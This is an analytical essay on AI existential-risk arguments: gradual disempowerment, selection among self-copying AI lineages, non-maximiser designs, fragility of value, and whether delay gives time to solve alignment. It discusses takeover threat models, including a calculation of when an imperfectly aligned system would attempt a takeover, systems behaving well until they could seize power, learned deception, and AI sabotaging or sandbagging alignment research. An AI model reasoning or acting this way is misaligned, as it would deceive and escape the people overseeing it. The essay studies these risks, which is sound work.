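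Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, that a few powerful people might agree to slow the race. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, and governments can regulate the companies. Because the leaders face the same choice repeatedly, each side can punish the other for breaking an agreement, which makes cooperation stable. Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the AI companies would all lose their power if truthful AI advisers warned them that this was about to happen.

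In the comments on Davidson's notes, one of Kulveit's co-authors found it easy to imagine a leader knowingly accepting a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI do as it pleases with the leader's domain afterwards. Each person who took such a bargain would gain a short-term advantage, so others would have to take it too or drop out. The co-author also expected safe systems to perform considerably worse than unsafe ones. In that case, people could know how to align AI and still not do it, because doing so would put them too far behind their competitors.

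Davidson replies to the example of the hundred-year bargain that leaders who had solved alignment could hand control to an AI that represented their interests. This is convincing if such an AI is about as capable as the alternatives. So the disagreement is partly about how much performance a developer gives up for safety, which people can measure as they go. Agreements also become more feasible when safety requires giving up little performance, since a country that keeps its promise then loses less if another breaks it.

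### Owning what AI systems run

The 30-year figure concerns resources that AI systems run but do not necessarily own. Davidson's main economic objection is that people will still own capital after their labour has lost its value. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do, competition among these easily copied workers could drive their wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to save. People could also tax AI incomes at more than 50 per cent. On this view, people could own everything in the table throughout the 50 years.

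*How to Count AIs* (2026) offers a legal version of this idea, in which AI agents operate through corporations that have human owners. The paper answers the objection that this would hasten gradual disempowerment by arguing that the profits from automation have to go somewhere. It accepts that other kinds of disempowerment will need political remedies.

Kulveit replied to Davidson that property rights feel solid in Britain or the United States only because the state enforces them, so people who live on investments rely heavily on the state staying friendly. Another comment pointed out that someone with a job who loses their savings can keep earning, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Kulveit also doubted that formal ownership would keep bringing real control. The British monarch once had a large say over customs revenue and now has almost none, though officials at His Majesty's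 Revenue and Customs still collect it in his name.

A commenter objected that this is a poor example of power slipping away unnoticed. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, his son James II lost his throne, and later British kings gave up their remaining powers after seeing what had happened to others, including Louis XVI of France. In a comparable future, AI systems would take some countries by force and the rest would give in, which is close to the older picture of an AI takeover. This is a strong objection to the idea that control would pass seamlessly. It is less reassuring about the result, since the kings still lost control to people who were better placed to run the country.

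A similar question is whether money gives people influence over culture. Davidson expects people to shape culture through what they pay for, however much of it AI systems produce. Kulveit answered that culture largely determines what people want, and that people with hardly any money can change the opinions of the very rich through anonymous social media accounts. Davidson pointed out that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. But they might own them as shareholders of companies that compete for attention, and today's shareholders don't prevent clickbait.

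Even if ownership protects people, it may protect only a few. Davidson accepts that the process could strip most people of power while a small group of owners and officials kept theirs. He guesses that everyone losing power despite alignment being solved is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If a few people ruled with obedient AI, premise 2 would be false, because people's choices would still determine the future, but the outcome could be terrible for most people.

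Davidson also tried to build the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading companies in several rival blocs, with AI systems that don't seek power but aren't fully aligned. To keep up, people have to use systems that return a little of the value they produce and divert more than 99 per cent of it to worthless ends. People then adopt ideologies that justify what they are doing, and many prefer an AI that doesn't tell them how much humanity is losing. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, although he still thought such a large cultural change unlikely. The case is important for premise 2 because the AI systems never seize power and their nominal owners keep all their legal rights.

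### Selection among minds that can copy themselves

Delegation and competition work through choices that people and institutions make. Some writers on AI risk, who draw on the economist Robin Hanson, think a slow and fairly kind takeoff would still end badly for another reason, which is natural selection among the AI systems themselves. They assume that:

- No worldwide halt to AI development is politically possible, and neither is a takeoff under worldwide control.
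- Superintelligent systems are moderately likely to be somewhat kind.
- Experiments on AI of nearly human ability teach developers a fair amount about systems somewhat beyond it.
- People keep increasingly capable systems under control and use them to build defences against runaway self-improvement.
- Nobody fully solves alignment before groups of powerful, partly aligned AI systems dominate the solar system.

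The scenario also gives people something like property rights and makes the Earth a protected zone at the start. Trouble arises because digital minds are easy to copy and modify. A lineage is a mind, its copies and the successors it builds. Most lineages might be content with what they have, but if even a few try to expand without limit, they will hold a growing share of everything. While the solar system has unused resources, everybody can grow at once. When those resources run out, lineages that spend some of what they have on kindness lose ground to those that spend everything on growth.

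Hanson calls the present a "dream time". For most of history, people lived near subsistence, but for the last few centuries wealth has grown faster than population, which lets people be more generous than subsistence would allow. Selection could end that period for digital minds much sooner than for people. Proponents of this argument guess, with moderate confidence, that most ordinary humans would die or die out 10 to 80 years after the takeoff, and they consider 80 years very optimistic.

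Expanding lineages could come to dominate even if they start out very rare. Suppose they begin with one part in 1,000 of all AI-run resources and grow by 30 per cent a year, while the others grow by 10 per cent. They would hold half of the resources after about 41 years. A law that reduced their growth advantage would only postpone this. If it cut their growth to 15 per cent, for example, they would take about 155 years to reach half. A law that removed the advantage entirely would prevent it, because their share would stay at one part in 1,000.

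Human history provides some evidence that the groups that reproduce fastest need not take over quickly. A few religious groups have far more children than their neighbours but haven't come to dominate their societies, perhaps because culture changes faster than populations do. This offers only limited reassurance about AI, because a lineage of programs could add members in seconds and check that each copy's values had not changed. Such checks would limit the new variation that evolution normally works on, but they would also preserve any greedy lineage that already existed.

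Superintelligent systems might see the danger and agree to prevent it. The argument's supporters accept that this would solve the problem if it happened early enough, while lineages that cared about something besides growth still held most of the power. That time could be short, because minds that run thousands of times faster than human ones could pass through many generations within a year. It is hard to say whether they would agree in time, because nobody knows how difficult it is for one such mind to verify another's promises.

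The argument from selection depends heavily on the assumption that worldwide control is impossible. On Earth, a lineage needs chips, electricity and buildings, all of which governments can inspect and cut off, so it could grow without limit only if governments allowed it or were too weak to stop it. Lineages that had already reached other stars would be much harder to restrain. Selection therefore seems a serious reason to expect people to lose control eventually if nobody governs expansion, but not a reason to think that governing it is impossible.

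### Resistance and correction

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for treating people as onlookers. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out almost all of the opposition that new technology usually meets. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who lose from it. He also thinks the European Union, China and the United States will adopt AI at different speeds under different laws, which makes a steady, uniform loss of human control across the world unlikely.

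His criticism is persuasive against any forecast of a single path, but whether it helps people keep control is less clear. He grants that the machine breakers had little lasting direct effect and that present protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect an AI-equipped security force to suppress any revolution, but he objects that they only assume this. Timing could be decisive, because resistance has the best chance while employers and governments still need the people who resist. Different laws in different regions would preserve alternatives, but as Christiano warned, the cautious regions might fall behind.

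A more basic reply is that the forecast has too many steps. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* consists of six linked claims. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about 26 per cent. Control could also pass to AI by other routes, so the total probability of that happening is higher. Still, anyone who plans for one detailed outcome could easily prepare for the wrong one.

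One objection to the selection argument is that people today are like someone who saw the first steam engines in 1712. That person might have foreseen mills, ships and trains, but not aircraft or computers, and any detailed plan for a good outcome would have failed or done harm. On this view, people today would do better to deal with the dangers they can already see, such as a permanent authoritarian government, and correct course as they go. Davidson likewise argues that gradual disempowerment is less urgent than a sudden takeover, because people will understand it better once it begins and could use powerful AI to respond.

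People could correct course after 1712 because steam engines never became able to stop them. With AI, they could do so only until the change became irreversible, so they would need to know roughly when that point was near. Kulveit and colleagues propose some measures that might help, such as the share of output that goes to AI rather than to labour or capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. None of these would directly measure whether people could still take a decision back from AI. A government could learn more about that by occasionally taking one back and observing the result.

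### What staying in charge would take

People could stay in charge without doing most of the work or making most of the decisions. They would have to keep the power to overrule AI systems and understand enough to know when to use it. Armies, police and anything else that enforced laws and property rights would have to keep obeying people, even when obedience was inconvenient. People would also need truthful advice about their own position.

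To keep control, people would have to be able to manage without any particular AI system for long enough to replace it. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) describes autonomy as roughly the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others turn hostile, and argues that pursuing efficiency often erodes it. Farms, power stations and engineers that can work without AI cost money every year but help only in an emergency. A country that competes hard with its neighbours will be tempted to do without these backups.

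None of this would last if somebody could gain a permanent advantage by ignoring it. People would have to keep stopping every company, country or AI lineage that tried to grow without limit, because one irreversible failure would end the arrangement. An institution with the power to do that forever would itself be dangerous. If AI systems ran it, people would stay in charge only as long as they could control those systems, and if a few people ran it, they could rule everyone else.

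Perhaps people don't need to stay in charge indefinitely. Davidson thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be much better than keeping them, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing could be a grave mistake. Human control would then have to last only until people could tell which AI systems should take over. People would make Premise 2 true by choice, and the danger would be doing so too early.

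## Whether a future run by non-maximisers would be a catastrophe

If people hand over control too early, the outcome depends on what the AI systems in charge favour. Premise 3 of the postponement argument is that such systems can favour bad things without being maximisers. One example is the agent that builds granite spheres for one second in every five. In the formula for the later risk, b is the chance of an existential catastrophe when AI systems are in charge and alignment is unsolved. The argument needs a stronger claim than premise 3, because b could be fairly low if systems with modest or mixed aims tended to leave people a good future.

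### Many motives instead of one goal

In the discussion under *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, the post's writer expected an agent with several objectives to be far safer than one with a single simple objective. The writer relied partly on shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent many separate motives, each of which influences its decisions only in some situations.

A critic replied that human values might get only a small share of the universe if only one or a few of the motives concerned people. The critic added that even those motives might have to concern people in exactly the right way to avoid a dystopia. The critic also asked why an agent that never maximised anything would not itself be an existential catastrophe, since it might spend astronomical resources on things people don't value, or on nothing.

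The phrase "astronomical waste" comes from the title of an essay by Bostrom. According to Forethought, Bostrom argued there that anyone who wants to maximise total wellbeing, and is neutral about risk, should put reducing existential risk before everything else. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* cites an estimate that about four billion galaxies are within reach. A satisficer that already had enough might leave almost all of them unused. People would lose little if they could settle the rest themselves, but if AI systems were in charge, those systems would decide whether people could.

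A defender of shard theory answered that it is much easier to get part of an agent's motivation right than all of it, and that when more interests take part in bargaining, it is more likely that some of them are good. The defender also separated two claims that the critic might be conflating. The first is that an agent's values must be so exact that, out of all conceivable plans, the one it finds most appealing is good for people. The defender thought this was a hopeless goal, and an unnecessary one because real agents don't work that way. The second is that people's fate depends on many details of how an agent's kindness affects its decisions. The defender found this plausible and thought those details might be very hard to get right.

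Suppose an agent has 20 motives, divides its resources equally among them, and each motive has an independent 5 per cent chance of being good for people. The chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for an agent with a single motive. Having more motives therefore makes it more likely that people get something, but the expected share of resources going to good motives is still 5 per cent, because each motive controls only a twentieth of the total. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because one fault in training could spoil all the motives.

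Agents with many motives may not stay that way. A supporter of shard theory has granted that a wide range of such minds would settle into maximisers of some utility function. If that function is a compromise between the old motives, its exact form matters a great deal. Suppose an agent gives x units of resources to people and y units to granite spheres, and its utility is

U = 100 ln x + y

When people already have x units, giving them one more adds about 100/x, while one more unit for spheres always adds 1, so the agent stops giving to people once they have 100. That is half of the total if there are 200 units, but only 0.01 per cent if there are a million. An agent that split the million equally between its two motives would give people 500,000. Non-maximising helps people here, as long as the agent keeps choosing that way. A commenter on the post worried about whether it would, because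 it is hard to align a system without knowing which of its properties would survive its own reflection.

The post's writer also hoped that such agents would develop some morality, because cooperation benefits them. Another commenter objected that cooperation is worthwhile only when each side can enforce the agreement, and that people could no more enforce one against a superintelligence than animals can against people. Pets are an exception, but they live under what the commenter called benevolent totalitarianism. The commenter later withdrew much of this objection, because developers can shape an AI system's motives directly in training, but still expected democracy to decay under aligned AI.

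### Whether value is fragile when optimisation is weak

The idea that an agent must care in exactly the right way comes from Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. He argues that a future without a detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". For example, minds that never got bored might replay one excellent experience for ever, and a successful civilisation without consciousness would have nobody to enjoy it. Carlsmith mentions Katja Grace's objection that these are rather specific ways for values to differ slightly from ours. The examples don't show that every small change in values would have the same effect.

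The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has found is a stronger version of Maier and colleagues' point about searching too hard for a high score. A maximiser searches a huge space of options, and across that space a slightly wrong utility function may no longer be correlated with the right one. If so, the option that scores highest on the wrong function is on average no better, by the right one, than an option picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, since someone would have to show when and why the correlation breaks down.

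The harm done by an AI system with an incomplete goal can depend heavily on how hard it pursues that goal. In a toy example, a society divides ten units of effort between happiness and novelty, and its true value is the product of the two, so it is worthless if either is missing. With five units of each, the value is 25. An AI system that counts only happiness then takes charge. A maximiser would move all ten units to happiness, reducing the value to 10 × 0 = 0. A system that pushes only weakly and moves a single unit would reduce it to 6 × 4 = 24, a loss of 4 per cent.

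Weak optimisation therefore avoids the collapse, provided that its effects don't accumulate. If the system moved another unit each century, the value would fall from 24 to 21, 16, 9 and 0 after 400 years. Weak optimisation would then only have postponed the collapse, and people might not notice much wrong for the first century or two. A system with no steady direction would be less likely to reach 0, because some of its later changes would undo earlier ones.

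Grace also thinks maximising is what makes so many goals deadly. A person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube could agree on red cubes, but they would conflict if each project might fail for lack of energy. Grace's pseudo-agents would have less reason than maximisers to fight anyone for energy.

However, a flourishing civilisation will not appear in an empty star system unless someone builds it, and weak optimisation does not make that happen. If the AI systems in charge don't value such civilisations and don't let people found them, that value will never exist, even though nothing has destroyed it. So the fragility of value is a strong reason to fear a maximiser with slightly wrong values, but the main worry about a weak optimiser is neglect.

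Carlsmith also points out that the argument about extreme search applies to people. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about most everyday cases, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to railway lines that share a track through a city and end up far apart. If small differences in values were always catastrophic, nearly everyone would be a paperclip maker from everyone else's point of view. Carlsmith doubts this and thinks many people would create a future much better than one full of paperclips.

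Some human wants level off as they are met, which might help protect people from one another, and Carlsmith asks whether designers could make an AI system's values do the same. The effect would depend on which values level off. In the example with the spheres, people end up with so little because the agent's concern for them levels off and its desire for spheres doesn't. If the reverse were true, the agent would soon have enough spheres and would give people nearly everything else.

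### Alive but not in control

Outcomes that people call "AI doom" can differ greatly. *Varieties of doom* lists seven morally distinct layers of it, the outermost of which is a feeling that the social world has come to an end. Four possibilities matter most for premise 3:

- AI systems kill everyone or let everyone die.
- People survive, but have no power over how they live.
- People live well and freely on a small share of the resources.
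- AI systems have lives that matter in themselves, which might make up for part of what people lose.

The last could be true alongside any of the others. Extinction is an existential catastrophe by definition, so the dispute is about the rest.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers the comfortable version likely if present AI development continues and soon leads to AI that can develop technology without people. It compares people's prospects with those of farm animals, which suffer because people profit from a process that hurts them, and of other species, which die out largely because protecting them is expensive or difficult. A mature superintelligence would have no use for human work, so it would gain nothing by treating people badly, and it could protect them with a tiny fraction of its resources. Even slight concern for people would be enough for it to do so, just as people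 wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took very few resources. Training on human writing might produce that much concern, and so might a partly successful attempt at alignment.

Commenters questioned whether slight concern would be enough. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. One commenter, repeating a comparison of Yudkowsky's, said that AI systems that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could spare that light as easily as a billionaire could spare a couple of dollars, but that most people who ask a billionaire for that much don't get it. Others replied that people do spend money on endangered species and historic objects, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be plenty. The first commenter accepted this but pointed out that the recipients don't choose what they are given. Jeff Bezos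 paid to raise Apollo 11 rocket engines from the sea floor, and an AI's equivalent might be to keep scans of human brains in storage.

A non-maximiser design could make a large difference here. A paperclip maximiser would take the last of the sunlight to make more clips. A satisficer that had met its target without that light would have no use for it, so even a very weak concern for people could be enough for it to leave the light to them.

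A more serious difficulty is that superintelligent systems in a hurry might use up the Earth first, because it is nearby, long before they had so many resources that sparing humanity would take only a small share. Someone conceded in the comments that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everyone now alive die and still give humanity a future by recreating it later from genetic data and internet archives. Another commenter thought that permanent but comfortable disempowerment would occur only if AI systems' concern for people fell within a narrow range, since people would die out if it were slightly weaker and would be given real power if it were slightly stronger. These objections make "baseline" seem too confident a word, though the post shows that extinction doesn't follow from misalignment alone.

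Some people would count comfortable disempowerment as a great loss whatever happened to the galaxies. *Against agents as an approach to aligned transformative AI* raises this objection even to aligned superhuman agents. It argues that they would permanently put invention and scientific discovery beyond people's reach, and that having other minds do these things on people's behalf would not be the same. People still enjoy chess decades after computers surpassed them, but they can switch the computer off. In a disempowered world, they would need AI's permission for anything that affected the AI.

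### How much a small share is worth

Suppose people permanently keep 1 per cent of all resources and live well on it, and nothing that AI systems do with the other 99 per cent has any value, good or bad. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on how value grows with resources. If value is proportional to resources, 99 per cent of it is gone. But perhaps the first resources matter most, because they pay for long and happy lives, and further ones add less and less. An illustrative formula with this shape, where r is the share that people keep, is

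value = r / (r + 0.001)

| Share people keep | Value lost if it is proportional to resources | Value lost under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1% |
| 1% | 99% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 91% |

The constant 0.001 is arbitrary, so the last column only illustrates a type of view. On the proportional view, people lose most of the value if they keep less than half of the resources, whereas under the formula they lose most of it only if they keep less than a thousandth. The answer to the dispute about agents with many motives also depends on which view is right. If value is proportional, an agent with 20 motives is no better on average than an agent with one. Under the formula, it achieves about 63 per cent of the possible value on average, compared with 5 per cent for an agent with one motive.

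Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, free and wonderfully happy, with no wars and hardly any suffering among animals or artificial minds. Suppose this future could be exchanged for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better. The gamble has the higher expected value if the better future is more than 1,000 times as good as the utopia. It easily could be if value is proportional to resources, because the utopia might need only one solar system and a single large galaxy has more than a hundred billion stars. Forethought would refuse the gamble however good the better future was, and most people probably would too. This is evidence against the view that value is proportional to resources, although intuitions about such large numbers may not be reliable.

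The view that value levels off also leaves some cause for concern. Forethought argues that even if there is a limit to how good a future can be, there is almost certainly no limit to how bad it can be. If AI systems used part of their 99 per cent in ways that caused enormous suffering, that suffering could outweigh everything good in people's 1 per cent.

What people do with their share may matter as much as its size. Perhaps the best possible use of resources yields 1,000 times as much value as an ordinary use. If so, people who spent a tenth of their 1 per cent on it would create as much value as an ordinary use of the entire universe. Forethought mentions a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. But perceived intensity usually grows much more slowly than the stimulus that causes it. Forethought considers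 such a large difference in value possible but would not bet on it.

### Between saved and ruined

The cut-off for an existential catastrophe is about half of the possible value, so a future that keeps 49 per cent is a catastrophe and one that keeps 51 per cent is not. This cut-off would hardly matter if nearly all futures were either excellent or close to worthless. In that case it would make sense to follow Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of maximising the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

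Forethought's *Against Maxipok* rejects both the rule and the all-or-nothing picture behind it. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from terrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but would also lock in authoritarian control and so make the whole future 5 per cent less valuable. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the value of the future if people do avoid it. The change in expected value is

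(P_new − P_old) × K_old + P_new × (K_new − K_old)

With K_old set to 1, this comes to 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04. The rule recommends the world government even though it makes things worse on average. A choice between AI designs could go wrong in the same way, for example if the design least likely to cause a catastrophe kept people under strict supervision for ever.

Forethought gives two general reasons to expect futures in the middle. The first is that different groups will probably divide up the resources, and if a star system is easier to defend than to conquer, the first division could last indefinitely. The total value would then depend on how much each group gets, and any division is possible. The second reason is uncertainty about ethics. Someone who gave equal weight to the two views in the table would put the loss from keeping 1 per cent at about 54 per cent, which is barely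 a catastrophe. Philosophers disagree, though, about whether to average over moral theories in this way.

Bostrom has suggested in reply that civilisations above a certain standard might all approach the best possible future over time. If so, a merely decent society would eventually come close to it. Forethought counters with the example of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. An AI system in charge might do the same, whether or not it is a maximiser.

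The effects of anything short of an existential catastrophe might also fade in the long run. Forethought doubts this because AI could make institutions permanent. A digital system can copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check later versions against the original. This supports premise 3, since even a mildly bad arrangement could last. But the argument applies best to systems that have something definite to preserve. A society run by systems with no stable goals might drift out of any arrangement, good or bad.

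### If AI systems matter in themselves

The calculations so far have given no value to anything AI systems do for themselves. That may be a mistake under total utilitarianism, which counts wellbeing equally wherever it occurs. A desire for paperclips may seem as pointless as a person's desire for a luxury watch, but satisfying either desire could be good for whoever has it. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a simple flatworm, so it may arise in many kinds of complex mind. AI systems that learned from human writing might also pick up many human ideas about what is valuable, even if nobody managed to align them.

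The argument also gives reasons to doubt that aligned AI would be much better by this standard. Few people want to fill the universe with happy minds. Most would use their new wealth for themselves and their families, and many would keep wild places as they are. Whether their AI systems were conscious would depend mainly on whether conscious or unconscious systems were cheaper to run, as it would without alignment. So a total utilitarian might regard alignment as roughly neutral, with large uncertainty in both directions.

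If the argument is right, it changes the figures considerably. Suppose value is proportional to resources and each unit that AI systems use is worth a fraction w of what it would be worth in human hands. If people keep 1 per cent of resources, the future has 0.01 + 0.99w of its possible value, which is more than half whenever w is above about 0.49.

There are good reasons to doubt that w is so high. Christiano has objected that future AI may resemble companies more than children. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and pursuing its strange equivalent of profit. Its systems could be conscious, as in the utilitarian argument, but nobody knows whether they would be, or whether they would be happy. If the best uses of resources are far better than ordinary ones, wellbeing that arises as a by-product would also be worth little compared with what a deliberate effort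 could achieve. Non-maximisers might do somewhat better here than a paperclip maker, because a system with many motives is more likely to have one that favours happy minds.

Utilitarianism is not the only relevant view. Even supporters of this argument accept that it would be terrible if AI systems killed everyone alive, but they think it would not be far worse than what people already face, the deaths of billions from old age over the coming decades. Many people disagree, because they care about the survival of humanity as well as about each person. But anyone who cares mainly about people now living has little reason to mind who gets the distant galaxies. For them, a future in which AI systems ran everything and gave each living person a long, free and prosperous life might not be a catastrophe.

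## When the delay gives enough time to solve alignment

If people solve alignment before AI systems take charge, it hardly matters what an unaligned system would have done with the future. Premise 4 of the postponement argument is that nothing in a non-maximiser design ensures that people will solve alignment in time. That is literally true, and equally true of a slow takeoff. But the later risk depends on how likely people are to solve it in time, and a delay can make that much more likely without guaranteeing it.

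### How much time is enough

Suppose that solving alignment takes 20,000 researcher-years. A thousand researchers would need 20 years. If AI triples their output, they need a little under 7 years, which is soon enough if AI systems would otherwise take control in 10. But AI that is good at alignment research is probably also good at making AI more capable. If those gains let AI systems take control in 5 years, the researchers finish too late.

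| Case | Years needed | Years available |
|---|---|---|
| People work alone | 20 | 10 |
| AI triples alignment research and nothing else | 6.7 | 10 |
| AI also doubles the speed of other AI research | 6.7 | 5 |
| The same, with a two-year halt to other AI research | 6.7 | 7 |
| The same, with 1,500 researchers instead of a halt | 4.4 | 5 |

If AI speeds up alignment research by a factor k and other AI research by a factor m, the alignment researchers finish first when

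20 / k < 10 / m

so k has to be more than twice m. Speeding up both equally doesn't help a field that starts this far behind. If k and m are both 3, the researchers need 6.7 years and have 3.3.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows how much work alignment will take. Research doesn't divide neatly among workers either, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. And having enough years on paper isn't sufficient. A delay is most likely to resolve the problem if:

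- failures appear early, while people can still reverse them;
- what people learn from weaker systems remains true of stronger ones;
- safe AI systems can do useful alignment research;
- nobody deploys a dangerous system in the meantime;
- people keep the power to stop;
- nobody makes a lasting commitment too early.

### Early failures and correction

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, then a PhD student, made an extremely rough guess that there was a 90 per cent chance advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people. He thought this would hold even if the field of AI safety vanished, as long as its existing work and conscientious AI researchers remained.

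His main reason was that he expected AI to develop gradually. A system twice as capable as a person would come before one three times as capable, so AI systems would fail in smaller ways before any could fail in a way that killed everyone. He expected researchers to fix the causes of these failures rather than patch the symptoms and redeploy. He cited as a precedent the large amount of research on fairness that began once people noticed AI systems were often unfair. He put the chance of doom at about 70 per cent if AI instead went from below human level to far above it within a week, though he trusted that figure even less.

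Shah's 90 per cent estimate covers only takeovers, early or late, by AI systems that pursue their own goals against people. He said it still seemed entirely possible that people would slowly cede power to AI systems that did things better, until those systems ran the whole economy and people had little say in it. He thought this could effectively be an existential catastrophe, even though nobody would have deceived anyone. His estimate therefore leaves out the gradual handover, which could also make premise 2 true and is much of what the postponement argument is about.

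By December 2025 Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can). He explained his later view to Rob Wiblin on the podcast of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He considers catastrophic misalignment plausible, but has seen no argument that we should expect it by default. He thinks developers might well accidentally teach a system to deceive them. But they train systems on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month, so he thinks such a system would most naturally learn to grab reward within that time rather than plan a takeover over many years. He grants that a short-term habit of deception might grow into a long-term one.

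Shah still expects people to notice many problems in advance, but he takes little comfort from the good behaviour of present models. His original worry was about AI whose arguments people would struggle to follow, and he thought current systems had not reached that point. His position is more cautious than a forecast that the methods of 2025 will keep working.

The Hugging Face break-in fits his expectation that serious failures will come before fatal ones. It is less clear that developers can correct the failures they find. Shah told Wiblin that a model like Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly interfere with meeting others. His team can therefore make only a few such changes at a time. Filters outside the model are quicker to adjust, but they can't solve every problem. People may also lose one of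 their best ways of noticing failures, reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. According to Wiblin's summary, Shah's median guess was that this would remain useful for another four or five years.

Gradual progress can also be too fast for developers to correct faults. Suppose they take three months to find, understand and repair one. They can finish before the next generation of models if a new one appears every year, but if one appears every month, three more will arrive before the repair is ready, however small the steps between them. Shah expects that once AI can do AI research, progress will stay smooth relative to the computing power and labour that go into it but become much faster in calendar time. He still expects the process to take years, because the first automated researchers will be expensive and inefficient.

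Non-maximiser designs could help people find faults early. An agent that gains nothing from events after its current task has no reason to behave well now in order to take power later, so its faults should show up in ordinary tests more often than those of a system with a long-term goal.

### The test that nobody can repeat

Yudkowsky and Soares object that the most important test happens only once. Developers can try a method on a hundred systems that are too weak to take over, and improve it after each failure. The first system that could take over is a new case, and if the method fails there, nobody will be able to try again. Carlsmith calls this test the first safety-critical try. Shah accepts part of the objection, agreeing that methods have to carry over from systems that can't take over to systems that can, and that a system that knew when it could take over might behave well until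 then.

A slow takeoff doesn't remove this difficulty, because people still get only one attempt at the first strong system, however much they practise on weak ones. Shah answers that the underlying problems exist in both weak and strong systems. For example, people can already work on how to supervise a system that knows more than they do and how to read what happens inside a model. This is a good reason to expect practice to help, but it doesn't show that practice will be enough.

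Carlsmith replies that the line needn't be sharp. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume a system so dominant that it can take over without losing anything, in which case even a faint wish for power would be enough to make it try. Suppose instead that a system values a successful takeover at 10, a failed attempt at −50 and ordinary obedience at 0. If it has a 99 per cent chance of success, an attempt is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4, so it tries. If its chance is 60 per cent, an attempt is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14, so it doesn't. Security that makes success uncertain can therefore keep an imperfectly aligned system obedient, and so can strong motives not to attempt a takeover. But a much more capable system would need much better security, so this helps most with systems of intermediate ability.

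People would then go from one generation of AI to the next in small steps, and the risks would add up. If each of ten generations has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, given that the last one was, the chance that all ten are safe is about 60 per cent. Twenty steps with half the risk each give about the same result. Smaller steps therefore help only if they reduce the risk per step by a larger factor than they increase the number of steps.

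The forum discussion *Rohin Shah on AGI safety* quotes Shah as saying that his team often looks between three months and five years ahead and doesn't try to foresee every problem AI development will cause. One participant takes this to mean that the team would support a pause if it saw imminent danger, though Shah doesn't say this in the quoted passage. Planning a few years ahead suits a takeoff in small steps, but it would fail if the first system able to take over arrived sooner than the planners expected.

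What people learn during a delay may also not apply to later designs. Suppose people spend ten years using quantilisers and systems that pursue only short tasks, and competition then leads developers to build agents with long-term goals. People would have learned a lot about supervising the earlier systems, but much less about what the new agents do when they have a real chance to gain power. The non-maximisers would then have postponed the hard part of the problem without making it much easier. They do more good if developers keep using similar designs as AI improves, or if the early systems help researchers study the later ones.

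### AI systems as alignment researchers

Carlsmith bases a plan on the second possibility in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He fears that AI could rapidly speed up the development of more capable AI while the work of making it safe still depends on people, who are slow and few. He doesn't think anyone should count on alignment being easy or on AI developing slowly by default. So he wants people to aim first for AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. People and these systems would then work out together how to make much more capable AI safe.

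Carlsmith argues that using aligned AI to help solve alignment is not circular, because an expert-level AI researcher should be no harder to make safe than a superintelligence, and is probably much easier. If people could align a superintelligence without help, they could also align this weaker system. Even if they couldn't, they might still be able to align the weaker system and use its help to align a superintelligence.

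Carlsmith would begin with research that experiments or formal proofs can check. For instance, people can test whether a training method makes a model lie less. It is harder to test whether an honesty score is good evidence about a future system that could fool its examiners, because people have to settle much of that question by thinking about it. He hopes that a huge amount of checkable research would produce better ways to evaluate the research that is harder to check.

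A system that secretly pursued its own aims could sabotage this research or do it badly on purpose. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the first capable AI researchers won't have such aims. If they would have them by default, developers might be able to detect and prevent this, or use systems that lack long-term goals. He mentions MONA-type training as one way to get such systems. A whole field can work towards a distant result while each AI system in it completes a short task, so the limits that make non-maximisers poor long-term planners matter less in a research assistant. People could also give untrustworthy systems only work that they can check very thoroughly, but Carlsmith says that this idea should scare us and that people should look for a different plan first.

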